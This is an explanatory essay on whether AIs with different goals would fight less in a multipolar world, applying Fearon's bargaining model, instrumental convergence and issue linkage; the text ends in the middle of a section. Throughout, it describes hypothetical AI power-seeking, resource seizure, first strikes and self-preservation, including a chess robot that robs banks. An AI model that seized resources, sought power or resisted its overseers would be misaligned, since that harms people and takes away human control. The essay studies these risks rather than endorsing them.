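# Whether complementary resource demands make a multipolar AI world less prone to conflict

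## The argument for peace through different wants, and the bargaining model of war

A multipolar AI world is one in which several AI systems, or groups of them, hold substantial power and none can dictate to the rest. In a unipolar world, a single system prevails. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it, disagree about whether a multipolar world would be peaceful. The simplest version of the question is whether two AIs with different goals must fight if they share a limited stock of land, materials and energy. One makes as many paperclips as it can, the other makes as many pencils, and both can plan and do damage.

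Saying that an AI "wants" something is shorthand. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats an AI's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does, without making any claim about an inner life, and bargaining theory requires only preferences in this sense. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists some things AIs might plausibly bargain over, including shares of computing power and the specification of a successor that several AIs train together. In the AI Futures Project's near-future scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the leading AI company has two rivals only one month behind it.

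In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that several superintelligent systems would be safer for humanity than one. If, for example, one new system in ten shares human values, a single winner has a one-in-ten chance of being a friendly ruler, while a large population of systems would almost certainly include some advocates for humans. But this judgement holds only if the systems do not fight each other persistently, since humans could die as bystanders.

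The pseudonymous writer titotal argued in 2022 that AIs with different goals would fight. In titotal's example, a paperclip maximiser, which values only the number of paperclips, and a pencil maximiser are mortal enemies because only one of them can fill the universe with its product. An AI that counts only red paperclips gains nothing from a universe of blue ones, so even two versions of the same program could become enemies if its developers adjust the goal. Titotal expected all the AIs to fight one another, since each would have reason to destroy every other. The argument rests on assumptions common in writing about AI risk, mainly that most advanced AIs will be single-minded maximisers with fixed goals. Titotal accepted these for the sake of argument but did not fully share them.

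Titotal also doubted that the AIs could keep a truce, and used a table of payoffs to show why. Two AIs that wait and build up strength score 50 each, and two that attack each other score 20 each. An AI that attacks while its rival waits scores 51 and leaves the rival with 10. Attacking therefore scores higher whatever the rival does (51 against 50, or 20 against 10), so both attack and both end up with 20. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. But the 50 stands for an even chance of winning a later fight, so Titotal's AIs choose only between fighting now and fighting later. The table doesn't include the option of permanently dividing the universe. One reader suggested this in reply, proposing that the red and blue maximisers could agree on, say, 70% red paperclips and 30% blue, in line with their relative power.

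In *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*, Matthew Barnett (2024) makes the best-known case for compromise. He argues that agents with different values can usually do better by trade than by conquest, so long as none of them is strong enough to ignore the rest. A paperclip maximiser could earn a wage and spend it on paperclips. If it tried to seize the world instead, it might fail and lose everything. Each ally it recruited would make it more likely that someone exposed the plan. Even a successful war would waste resources that a trade would have saved.

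Barnett mainly considers AIs and humans who share a legal system and can make agreements within it. Titotal's AIs have no such system, because the only available enforcer would be another AI that wants both parties gone. So the two writers disagree more about the circumstances AIs will face than about what a maximiser would do in any given situation.

For titotal, a difference in goals is what makes two AIs enemies. For Barnett, it is something that trade can accommodate. A bolder argument treats the difference as itself a cause of peace. Agents that want different things need not take them from each other, and each may be able to have most of what it wants. Written out, the argument has four premises:

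1. AI systems with different goals demand different resources.
2. Where demands differ, a peaceful division is worth more to each system than a fight in which the winner takes all.
3. The more the systems gain from peace, the less often they fight.
4. The systems can divide what they dispute, and each can count on the others to keep the deal.

If all four premises hold, a world of AIs with varied goals should see less conflict than a world of AIs that all want the same things. Later sections test these premises. The argument is strongest when demands are complementary, meaning that each agent values most what the others value least. An AI that proves theorems needs computing power, and an AI that restores wetlands needs land, so they have little to quarrel about. The argument fits the paperclip maker and the pencil maker less well because, although neither has much use for the other's raw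 materials, both factories run on electricity. Even a large gain from peace is of little use to parties who cannot trust each other. The theory that links gains from peace to the chance of war comes from political science, where it grew out of a puzzle about states.

### Fearon's bargaining model

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war eventually produces. The puzzle is why they fight instead. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that this puzzle remains even when each side expects to gain more than it loses, which was a common explanation for some wars.

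In his model two parties, A and B, dispute one good that they can divide in any proportion. Call the whole good 1 and A's share $x$, so that B gets $1 - x$. If they fight, A wins everything with probability $p$, B wins everything with probability $1 - p$, and the fighting costs them $c_A$ and $c_B$ whoever wins. A party's war value is what it expects from fighting, which is its chance of winning times the prize, minus its costs. For A that is $p - c_A$, and for B it is $1 - p - c_B$. If neither party has a taste for gambling or an aversion to it, A prefers any share above its war value to a fight. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than its own war value, and this puts a ceiling on A's share. Both prefer peace whenever

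$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B.$$

The bargaining range is the set of peaceful divisions that both A and B prefer to fighting. In these divisions, A's share lies between A's war value and 1 minus B's war value.

If the two sides have even chances of winning and war has a cost of 0.1 for each, then each has a war value of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and both do better than war with any deal that gives A a share between 0.4 and 0.6. Because their war values are above zero, each side could truthfully report that it expects to profit from fighting, even though it would profit more from such a deal.

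The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, 0.2 in the example, and the balance of power determines only where the range lies. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9 and stays as wide. B has to accept a much worse deal, but both sides still prefer a deal to a war. The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, instead measures the costs as the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. With even chances and a fifth of the prize destroyed, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from war, and the range again runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

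The same reasoning applies to a paperclip maximiser. Half of the available matter makes about half as many paperclips as all of it, so by its own standard the maximiser should prefer a settlement that guarantees it half to an even chance of winning everything, minus the losses from fighting. Goals alone would make AIs "mortal enemies" only if they were stranger than this, so that anything short of total control was worth almost nothing. The remaining part of titotal's case is the worry that the AIs could not enforce a settlement.

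The bargaining range exists even though A and B want exactly the same good. Different wants can widen it by raising $c_A$ and $c_B$, the costs of war, which Fearon measures relative to what each side would gain by winning. If two states see little to gain from beating each other, their costs in this sense are large even when neither expects much damage. The same applies to an AI that has little use for its rival's possessions, so the bargaining range between them is wider.

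Fearon's result needs three assumptions, none of which he thinks is very strong. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if the parties' estimates of it differ. Second, neither party would rather toss a coin for everything than take half for certain. (If the parties dislike risk, the bargaining range is wider, and it exists even when fighting costs nothing.) Third, the good can be divided finely enough for some possible deal to fall inside the range. Fearon also leaves out leaders who act irrationally and leaders who start wars whose costs other people bear. The second omission may matter for AIs, because if most of the harm from a clash between two AIs fell on humans, the AIs' own costs would be small and their bargaining range narrow.

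### Why rational parties fight anyway

If a range always exists under these conditions, rational parties must go to war because something stops them from finding a deal inside it or from keeping to one. Fearon finds two such causes convincing, private information and commitment problems, and accepts a third, indivisible goods, mainly in principle.

Private information is something one party knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and the other does not. In Fearon's illustration, two players can divide 100 dollars or pay 20 dollars each to fight over the whole sum. With even chances, a fight is worth 30 dollars to each, so many divisions would leave both better off than fighting. If each is sure of winning, a fight is worth 80 dollars to each, and no division gives them both that much. Rational parties with the same evidence should not disagree so badly about who would win. If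 they do disagree, they could compare what they know, but usually one of them stands to gain by misleading the other, because a party that seems stronger or more determined gets a better deal.

This can end in war even when the parties agree about who would probably win. Suppose that each side is equally likely to win and A's cost of fighting is 0.1, but A thinks B's cost is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. A can demand 0.6 of the good, which B will accept in either case, or 0.9, which B will accept only if its cost is high. The larger demand gives A 0.9 half the time and a war worth 0.4 the other half, an average of 0.65. This is more than the certain 0.6, so A makes the larger demand and has a 50% chance of ending up at war. B can't prevent this by announcing that its cost is low, since it would say the same if its cost were high.

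Fearon sees a related pattern in the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew things about its own army that Russia did not. But Russia had no reason to believe mere claims about Japanese strength, and if Japan had explained how it meant to win, it might have spoiled the plan.

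AIs could be better or worse at this than states. Goldstein, who writes about war between AIs and humans, expects difficulty, because scores on AI tests do not translate into odds of victory and no such war has ever happened. Jesse Clifton (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, is more hopeful about dealings between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with broadly human abilities or better. Two AGIs could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the bargain requires. Clifton doubts, though, that AIs will be able to do this early on. They may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can build a transparent copy.

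A commitment problem arises when all sides prefer a deal to fighting, but the deal fails because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when everyone is fully informed. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than meet in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise. Repeated dealings often keep people honest, but they don't help here, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other even once gets killed.

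In the model, the temptation to strike first can rule out peace if it is large enough. Suppose the costs are still 0.1 each, but whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.65. A will then keep the peace only if its share is above 0.55, and B only if A's share is below 0.45. No share satisfies both. Many divisions would still leave both sides better off than an open fight on equal terms, but under each of them at least one side would gain by striking first. Titotal's table of payoffs describes a problem of this kind. A party whose power is growing faces another version of it, because it cannot credibly promise not to demand more once it is stronger.

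An indivisible good loses most of its value when the parties split or share it. If A and B can settle a dispute in only two ways, both may lie outside the bargaining range. Fearon's example is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War, but he doubts that such goods cause many wars by themselves. Most disputes have several parts, and a party that gives way on one can gain on another. It can also take payment, as France and Russia did when they sold Louisiana and Alaska to the United States. Another option is to draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to avoid a war over construction contracts. But the loser of a lottery may refuse to honour it, and for reasons of this sort the political scientist Robert Powell classed indivisibility as a commitment problem. AIs could easily divide computing power, and although a jointly trained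 successor is a single thing, its makers could write a compromise into its specification.

Clifton adds miscoordination to the list. Two AIs might each bind themselves in advance to accept no less than 55% of some good, each hoping the other has bound itself to accept less. The AIs then fight because both commitments are credible and they can't both be met. An improved ability to make binding promises would solve the gunslingers' problem but could make this one worse.

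These obstacles also explain why larger gains from peace could make war rarer. In the bare model even a narrow range of deals prevents war, so the model gives no reason to think that extra gains from peace make war rarer. Once there is an obstacle, the width of the range matters. In the first-strike example, no deal was stable when each side's cost was 0.1. If each side's cost is 0.2 instead, neither side gains by attacking when A's share is between 0.45 and 0.55. Fearon suggests that when the range is small, private information may also be harder to overcome and goods that are hard to divide may lead to war more often. He presents this as plausible but does not prove it as a general result.

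### War, costly conflict and the power to hurt

Goldstein uses "war" for large-scale, violent and sustained conflict that the parties fight to achieve some goal. Much of what could go wrong between AIs would not be war in this sense. Two AIs might sabotage each other's software for years, or spend most of their computing power guarding against each other, without any violence. The broader term is "costly conflict", which, following Clifton, means an outcome that is worse for all the agents involved than some other outcome open to them. The reasoning about bargaining ranges also applies to costly conflict, since $p$ and $c$ can describe any contest in which both sides lose something by contending.

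The argument requires conflict to be costly for "all the agents involved", but an AI that valued its rival's losses for their own sake might not find it costly. In that case, no alternative would suit both sides. Clifton thinks such pure spite is unlikely but notes that milder spite narrows the range of alternatives both sides would accept. He also points out that a conflict can be costly for humans without being costly for the AIs that wage it.

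Bargaining of this kind also presupposes that each party can hurt the other, or at least deny it something. Suppose A would win with probability 0.98 and the fight would cost it only 0.01. Its war value is then 0.97, and the best deal B can hope for is a share of 0.03. As A's advantage grows and its costs fall towards zero, the most that A would concede falls towards zero too. A peaceful deal is still possible, but it leaves B little better off than defeat would. Mohseni puts the general point in terms of the disagreement point, which is what a party would have if bargaining failed. A bargain guarantees each side only that much. If the stronger party can push the weaker one's disagreement point below what the weaker one had before they met, the weaker one may accept a peaceful and efficient deal and still end up worse off than if they had never met. Goldstein therefore applies the model only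 to AIs whose power is broadly comparable to that of humans, and remarks that it does not apply to people who step on ant-hills.

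## When demands are complementary, and whether those of AI systems would be

The first premise of the argument for peace is that AI systems with different goals demand different resources. Testing it requires a measure of how far two demands differ. Economists use the marginal rate of substitution, which is the amount of one resource that an agent would give up for one more unit of another. If $u(e, l)$ stands for how well an agent does with $e$ units of energy and $l$ units of land, then

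$$\text{rate} = \frac{\partial u / \partial e}{\partial u / \partial l}$$

is the amount of land it would give up, per unit, for a little more energy.

Suppose the AI that proves theorems and the AI that restores wetlands each hold 1,000 megawatts of power and 1,000 square kilometres of land. The theorem prover would give up 10 square kilometres for one more megawatt, while the wetland restorer would give up only a tenth of a square kilometre. If the restorer trades the theorem prover one megawatt for one square kilometre, both are better off. If each had been willing to give up exactly 10 square kilometres for one more megawatt, no swap of land for power would have helped them both.

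Two agents' demands are complementary to the extent that, when they hold the same amounts of everything, they would give up one resource for another at different rates. In the extreme case, each has no use for what the other wants. The condition about equal holdings matters because an agent with plenty of land and little power will trade with an agent in the opposite position even if their tastes are identical, and that reason for trading disappears once they have traded. Caring a thousand times as much about everything doesn't change an AI's rates, because each rate is a ratio of how much it values two resources, and the thousand cancels out. So two AIs can both want the whole world and still have complementary demands, as long as they would give up different amounts of one part of it to get more of another.

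An agent has a rate of exchange only if its preferences are reasonably consistent. An AI that preferred land to power, power to metal and metal to land would not have one. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested language models for such circular preferences by having them compare many pairs of outcomes. The circles became rarer as the models grew, falling below 1% in the largest, and a single scale of value fitted the models' choices more closely. These were stated preferences, but the results make it less far-fetched to describe future AIs in economists' terms.

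Economists use "complementary goods" to mean goods that people use together, such as left and right shoes. This is a different idea from complementary demands, and it can have the opposite effect. Two people who both need the only pair of shoes can be fierce rivals, and giving each of them one shoe helps neither. Chips and electricity are complementary goods for an AI, because a chip can't compute without power. If one AI held all the chips and another held all the electricity, both would want powered chips, so each would have a use for everything the other held, even though the two might look like natural partners.

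AIs with different goals can also have similar demands, because an AI's demands depend on what it needs to reach its goal with the technology it has. Besides electricity, the paperclip maker and the pencil maker both need steel, which the pencil factory uses in its saws and presses, and computer chips, which both AIs use for planning. The more of their budgets the two AIs spend on these common needs, the closer their rates will be. AIs that make the same product sometimes have different demands. If one AI counts only the paperclips on Earth and another counts only those on Mars, they have little reason to want the same ground.

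### Material, place, time and satiety

The wetland restorer and the theorem prover want different materials only as long as the prover cannot use a wetland for computation. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) estimate that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and that the living matter on it contains roughly 100 million joules of chemical energy. A prover that could burn the vegetation would get the equivalent of ten days' sunlight from it, and could then cover the ground with solar panels. As the prover's technology improves, its demand for land becomes more like the restorer's.

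AIs that care about different places may still compete for the same resources. For example, one AI might care only about what happens on Earth, while another wants to fill distant galaxies with paperclips. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that even the first AI would have a use for the rest of the universe. It could build computers out there to work out better ways of using the Earth, and it could build defences around the planet. Once an AI can launch a probe that copies itself, collecting distant matter takes so little effort that even small benefits justify it.

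Bostrom allows that these benefits may diminish steeply. If they do, the Earth-bound AI would give up an enormous amount of distant matter for a slight improvement at home, and the galaxy filler would make the opposite trade. Their demands are complementary even though both want everything. The argument is weakest on defence, because the Earth needs more protection if a powerful AI owns the galaxies than if they are empty.

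Two AIs' demands could be complementary if one is more patient than the other. Suppose an impatient AI values a unit of energy 10% less for each year it has to wait. It would give up nearly 200 units in fifty years' time for one unit today. A perfectly patient AI values energy equally at both dates, so the impatient AI could use most of the energy now and the patient one could own most of it later. But a patient AI also has reasons to want resources early. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro points out in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that an agent that acquires resources sooner can use them for longer and can keep others from getting them. If the patient AI could invest one unit today and have ten in fifty years, it would want at least ten later units for each one it gave up. Both AIs could still gain from trading one unit today for anywhere between 10 and nearly 200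 later units. The harder problem is that the patient AI would have to rely on a promise for fifty years.

Impatience doesn't remove an AI's interest in the far future, either. Bostrom concludes that an agent that discounts the future at a constant rate would keep expanding, because discounting shrinks both the value of a probe launched 100 million years from now and the value of the resources needed to launch it.

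The most promising difference is between satiable and insatiable goals. A satiable goal is one that a limited amount of resources satisfies almost completely. Suppose one AI preserves an archive and can get 99% of all the value it could ever get from a single power station, while another is a paperclip maximiser whose output rises in proportion to its energy. In a world with a thousand power stations, the archivist could keep one and lose almost nothing by leaving the other 999 to the paperclip maximiser. Two archivists could also coexist, each with its own power station, but this would be because there are plenty of power stations, since their demands are the same. Two insatiable AIs that run on the same input are the worst case, because whatever one gains the other loses.

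A goal may be harder to satisfy than it looks. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to check the count, with each check adding less certainty than the last. His example assumes that using the extra resources has no relevant downside and that the AI has nothing better to do. Among rivals, taking more resources could mean a fight. If another round of checks would raise the AI's certainty from 99.99% to 99.999%, fighting for the means to do it is a mistake whenever the fight has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the paperclips. Such an AI would be cautious about fighting its rivals, unless it came to see them as the main threat to its paperclips.

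*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) shows that agents with modest aims and agents with extravagant aims may want different kinds of power. Its example has ten possible outcomes. One kind of power, a veto, lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another, a boost, lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An "easy to please" agent, which finds nine of the outcomes perfect and one worthless, prefers the veto because it guarantees a perfect outcome, while the boost gives only an 11/12 chance of one. A "hard to please" agent, which values only one outcome, prefers the boost because it gives that outcome a 1/4 chance rather than 1/9. Tarsney uses the case to prove that no single ranking of options by power can predict what all agents will choose. The case also suggests a bargain in which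 an AI with modest aims is guaranteed an acceptable outcome and an AI with extravagant aims gets a better chance at the outcome it wants.

### Instrumental convergence

The main objection to the first premise is that very different goals require the same means. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The idea owes much to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which had already described drives to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

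Omohundro's later example is a chess robot that values only winning games against good players. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it would play better with money for chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It could get what it needs from others through trade, theft or murder. Bostrom adds that technology makes resources more interchangeable. A sufficiently advanced AI could use matter, space and energy for almost any purpose, so the difference between wood and steel would hardly matter to it. Energy, matter and computing power are shared inputs, meaning that all agents want them because they serve almost any goal.

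Security is another such resource, but unusually, one agent's supply can reduce another's. The defences that protect one AI may look like weapons to its neighbour, and how much protection an AI needs depends on how strong the others are. The archivist needs only one power station to run its archive, but it might want a hundred to defend itself if the paperclip maker next door has 999.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalize the argument. Their model has one agent and a universe divided into regions, some of which the agent may not care about. They prove that the agent will still take resources from a region it doesn't care about if doing so yields at least as many resources as it uses and lets the agent do better elsewhere. If the agent cares about the region a little, it still interferes whenever the benefit elsewhere outweighs the loss there.

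Their illustration is a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, ruining it for good, to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to change a 0 into a 1. If the agent scores a point for every 1 in the regions it cares about, it burns nearly every bit in a region it doesn't care about, as long as the regions it cares about have enough 0s to change.

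Suppose a second agent is added, so that A scores points only for the 1s in its own region and B only for the 1s in another. As long as A's region contains a 0, a bit from B's region is worth one point to A, because A can burn it and use the energy to make one more 1. A 1 that A already has is also worth one point, so A would swap its own 1s for B's bits at a rate of one for one. B would swap its 1s for A's bits at the same rate, even though the two goals have nothing in common. Once A has turned its last 0 into a 1, however, it has no further use for energy, and B's region is worth nothing to it. If the same is true of B, their demands are fully complementary. Instrumental convergence therefore makes A and B rivals only while they can still use more energy to advance their goals, and an agent with an insatiable goal always can.

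Experiments with simple simulated agents support the same conclusion. *Summary of the sequence* describes agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. When two agents had unrelated final goals, their instrumental goals tended to clash, and the agents competed unless the experimenters deliberately aligned their final goals. This is evidence against assuming that agents with unrelated goals will be indifferent to each other. It is weaker evidence about how strong the rivalry would be in a richer world, with more things to want and more ways to trade.

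AI developers already compete for the same chips, memory and electricity, even when their systems serve purposes as different as writing software and designing drugs. Systems with a single narrow purpose need these resources too. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) estimates that the 2016 version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which ran on about 1,200 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, drew more than 164 kilowatts. A human player's brain uses about 20 watts.

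This evidence is about what firms demand, and AIs might demand something else. AlphaGo did not want more processors, even if its owners did. An AI with its own goals would also need chips to think, so it would probably share some of the firms' demand. But firms also buy chips because customers pay for the results and investors fear falling behind, and an AI might not share those reasons. The firms' rivalry also does not show that shared inputs lead to violence, since firms mostly compete by outbidding each other in markets that courts and governments protect.

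### Why AIs might not want everything equally

Instrumental convergence isn't enough to establish the objection. It gives each AI a reason to want more energy, but it doesn't determine how much of anything else the AI would give up to get it, and whether demands are complementary depends on that. Shared inputs narrow the differences between AIs and sometimes eliminate them, as with A and B. Whether they do depends on how much of each AI's work uses the shared input and how much work it has left to do.

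Bostrom's strongest claims, those for unlimited expansion, also concern a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals. He grants that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find further acquisition worthwhile, and that a latecomer may find that its rivals have already taken whatever was within reach. He adds that the presence of other powerful agents raises strategic complications that nobody fully understands. Tarsney comes to a similar view. In his analysis, power-seeking is most predictable in agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. In a multipolar world, where pursuing power is risky and closes off other options, the thesis may not predict much about what an agent will do. These points strengthen the argument for peace in a stable multipolar world, but much less so in one where some AI sees a realistic chance of becoming the singleton.

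AIs that want the same resource can also end up seeking it in different places, because the source that is easiest to use differs between them. An AI in the asteroid belt and one on Earth may both want energy, but each will find different sunlight easiest to collect. (Differences in what each party can produce easily are also the starting point for the theory of comparative advantage.) Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn against relying too heavily on this. They argue that an AI with richer sources of energy elsewhere would still take the Earth's energy too, unless taking it used more resources than it yielded. This was their answer to writers who argued that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone because space contains so much more energy than the Earth. A rival AI is in a better position than a helpless region because it can defend itself, which increases the resources needed to take its energy.

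In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the inference that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, power could be useful to an AI that is not willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Thorstad has in mind AIs that might disempower humanity, but his reasoning applies equally to an AI that could rob another AI. He would still like the money, so his argument casts doubt only on whether an AI would take resources by force, not on whether it would want them.

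How reassuring this is depends on whether AIs will have such scruples. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sound moral reasons. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a system can give the right answer about an imaginary case and still act differently when a rival holds something it needs. Scruples about harming people also might not extend to harming other AIs.

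Wu makes a related suggestion in a brief passage of the dissertation on "diverse resource requirements". An AI with several objectives may need many kinds of resources, so it has to weigh more considerations when it makes a decision. The option that comes out best overall may not be the one that would help it control the world. Wu offers this variety within a single AI as a reason why that AI might not seek domination, but does not claim that it would bring peace among AIs. Wu expects the AIs' goals to conflict at least in part, and hopes that humans might survive because the AIs are busy with each other.

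Having varied needs might even make AIs' demands less complementary. An agent with several needs would divide its resources so that the last unit does equal good in each use, which Omohundro calls the "resource balance principle". It therefore has some use for nearly everything. An AI that only proves theorems and one that only restores wetlands can divide the world quite cleanly. But two all-purpose AIs that each need land, water, metals and computing power in similar proportions would trade one resource for another at similar rates, and their demands would overlap everywhere. Broad needs help most when the AIs also have scruples, or when each need is easy to satisfy.

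### Whether AIs would have similar goals

The discussion so far has assumed that the AIs have different goals. But developers often train AIs in similar ways, so the AIs may turn out similar too. In the discussion of *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a post about how alike advanced AIs will be, one side expected AIs to share much of their structure, and perhaps nearly all of the numerical weights that training produces, and therefore to cooperate easily. A critic replied that humans are also built alike and still fail to reach agreements. Even identical systems could come into conflict if they had indexical preferences, which are preferences about oneself, such as "I should be the one in charge".

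Two copies of a paperclip maximiser that each want as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them, demand the same steel at the same rate. They have no reason to fight over it, because steel held by either one serves both. They would be rivals for the steel if each wanted as many paperclips as possible in its own warehouse. Similarly, two AIs that each want power for themselves have identically worded goals that cannot both be achieved.

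This complicates the claim that AIs with varied goals would fight less than AIs that want the same things. The claim may well be true if each AI wants those things for itself, but it's false if they share one impersonal goal, since they would have almost nothing to fight about. Even then, some friction could remain. Omohundro notes that a copy of an AI is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's, which gives it a reason to prefer its own survival to another copy's.

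The two sides also disagreed about how similar AIs' goals will be. The critic expected AIs to share algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning, the further training that fits a general system to a particular task, and thought this could give them different goals. The other side replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system mostly directs it to a task without changing its fundamental goals. Both expected some indexical preferences, if only because an AI that faithfully serves its user takes on the user's interests. For example, two copies of one assistant working for rival companies would differ only in whose profits they were trying to raise.

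Unintended goals could follow the same pattern. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys that also learned to value collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Two agents with the same training would probably both want keys, and any key one of them took would be lost to the other. Training usually rewards an agent for what it achieves itself, so indexical goals may be a common by-product, in which case similar training would tend to produce rivals. This is a guess, however, about systems far more complex than a key collector.

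Competition could also make goals more alike after training. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an artificial general intelligence might rewrite its own goals to become better at bargaining, promising and threatening, provided that others could at least partly observe those goals. Under strong competition, such systems might end up with nearly the same goals, chosen for their effect on other agents. What AIs want would then become most alike where the argument for peace relies most on their wanting different things. This rewriting may make an AI easier to bargain with if it is aimed at striking better deals, but may not if it is aimed at making better threats.

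## How different valuations widen the range of peaceful deals

The second premise of the argument for peace is that when AIs have different demands, a peaceful division is worth more to each of them than a winner-takes-all fight. In Fearon's model, two parties have a reason to prefer peace even when they want exactly the same good, because both lose something by fighting. If they want different goods, they also gain from peace because each good can go to whichever party values it more. An invented example with two goods shows how large this second gain can be, and how quickly it shrinks when the AIs also need something in common.

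### Two goods and a shared input

As an illustration, suppose that A and B dispute one unit each of two divisible goods, X and Y. A gives X a weight of 0.9 and Y a weight of 0.1, so half of X is worth 0.45 to A, and everything together is worth 1. B has the opposite weights. If A takes X and B takes Y, each has 0.9, or 90% of what it would have if it owned everything. If both had A's weights instead, any gain for one would be an equal loss for the other, and their payoffs would add up to 1 however they divided the goods. (Adding the payoffs of two agents is only bookkeeping, since there is no common scale for paperclips and theorems. The total measures how close both can come to having everything.)

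Suppose, as before, that each side has an even chance of winning a war and that fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Each side then expects a payoff of 0.4 from war. With identical tastes, A's payoff from a peaceful deal can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. With opposite tastes, B can get the 0.4 it needs from four-ninths of Y, which leaves A with all of X and five-ninths of Y, worth about 0.96 to A. A's payoff from a peaceful deal can therefore lie anywhere between 0.4 and about 0.96, and so can B's.

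Opposite tastes also change how strong an AI must be before it prefers war to an even deal. With identical tastes, the even deal gives A 0.5, and A prefers war once its chance of winning passes 60%. With opposite tastes, the deal already gives A 0.9. Even a war A was certain to win would be worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, no more than the deal, because winning would add only Y, which A values little.

Now add a third good, Z, that both need equally. Z stands for a shared input such as energy, which instrumental convergence leads almost any AI to want. Let it carry 80% of each agent's weight, with X and Y dividing the other 20% in the same proportions as before. A's weights are then 0.18 for X, 0.02 for Y and 0.8 for Z. If the two split Z evenly and each takes its favourite of the other goods, each gets 0.4 + 0.18 = 0.58. Their payoffs add up to 1.16, so the total gain over pure rivalry has fallen from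 0.8 to 0.16. More generally, if the shared input carries a fraction $s$ of each agent's weight,

$$\text{gain over pure rivalry} = 0.8\,(1 - s).$$

| | Identical tastes | Opposite tastes | Opposite tastes and a shared input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side's payoff from an even deal | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| A's payoffs in deals that both prefer to war | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.96 | 0.4 to 0.76 |
| Chance of winning above which A would rather fight than keep the even deal | 60% | none | 68% |

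The shared input therefore reduces the gain but doesn't eliminate it, and the AIs are still somewhat safer than they would be if they wanted all the same things.

Most of these numbers depend on the assumption that the winner of a war takes everything. If the winner instead got three quarters of each good and the loser kept a quarter, they could still trade after the war. Swapping a quarter of one good for a quarter of the other would leave the winner with 0.95 and the loser with 0.45, an average of 0.7. After the cost of fighting, each side's war value would be 0.6 instead of 0.4, and A's acceptable payoffs would run only from 0.6 to about 0.93. If each side could seize and hold its favourite good, war would be worth 0.8 to both, and peace would be better only by the cost of fighting. Different tastes favour peace to the extent that war would prevent the two sides from benefiting from them,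 as it would if the loser were wiped out.

The example also assumes that the goods can be divided in any proportion, that both sides keep the deal, and that each knows the other's strength and preferences.

### Trading concessions across issues

Scholars of international politics call this kind of exchange issue linkage. Each side gives way on the issue it cares less about. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, notes that linking issues can sometimes expand the range of agreements that both sides prefer to conflict. Legislators often make such trades. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, gives the example of an independent senator who holds the balance of power and supports several of the government's major bills in exchange for the one policy the senator cares about most.

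*The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) proves that a simple rule identifies the deals that waste nothing when there are many goods. A and B line the goods up, from those A values most relative to B to those B values most relative to A, and cut the line at some point. A takes everything before the cut and B takes the rest. In any other division, A holds some of one good and B some of another that they could swap to the benefit of both. A and B therefore disagree only about where to cut. A shared input, which both value equally, sits in the middle of the line. In the example with Z, an even deal cuts through it, so A and B would haggle over energy even though they agree about who should have X and Y.

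States often fail to link issues even when they could in principle. Fearon observes that rulers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries could trade territory more easily than leaders in the nineteenth and twentieth, partly because nationalism made such deals politically damaging at home. An AI with no public to answer to might bargain more like the earlier rulers.

The bargaining range contains many possible deals, and the parties still have to settle on one. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in 1950. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the payoffs from a deal and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are what the parties would get without one, the Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises

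$$(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B).$$

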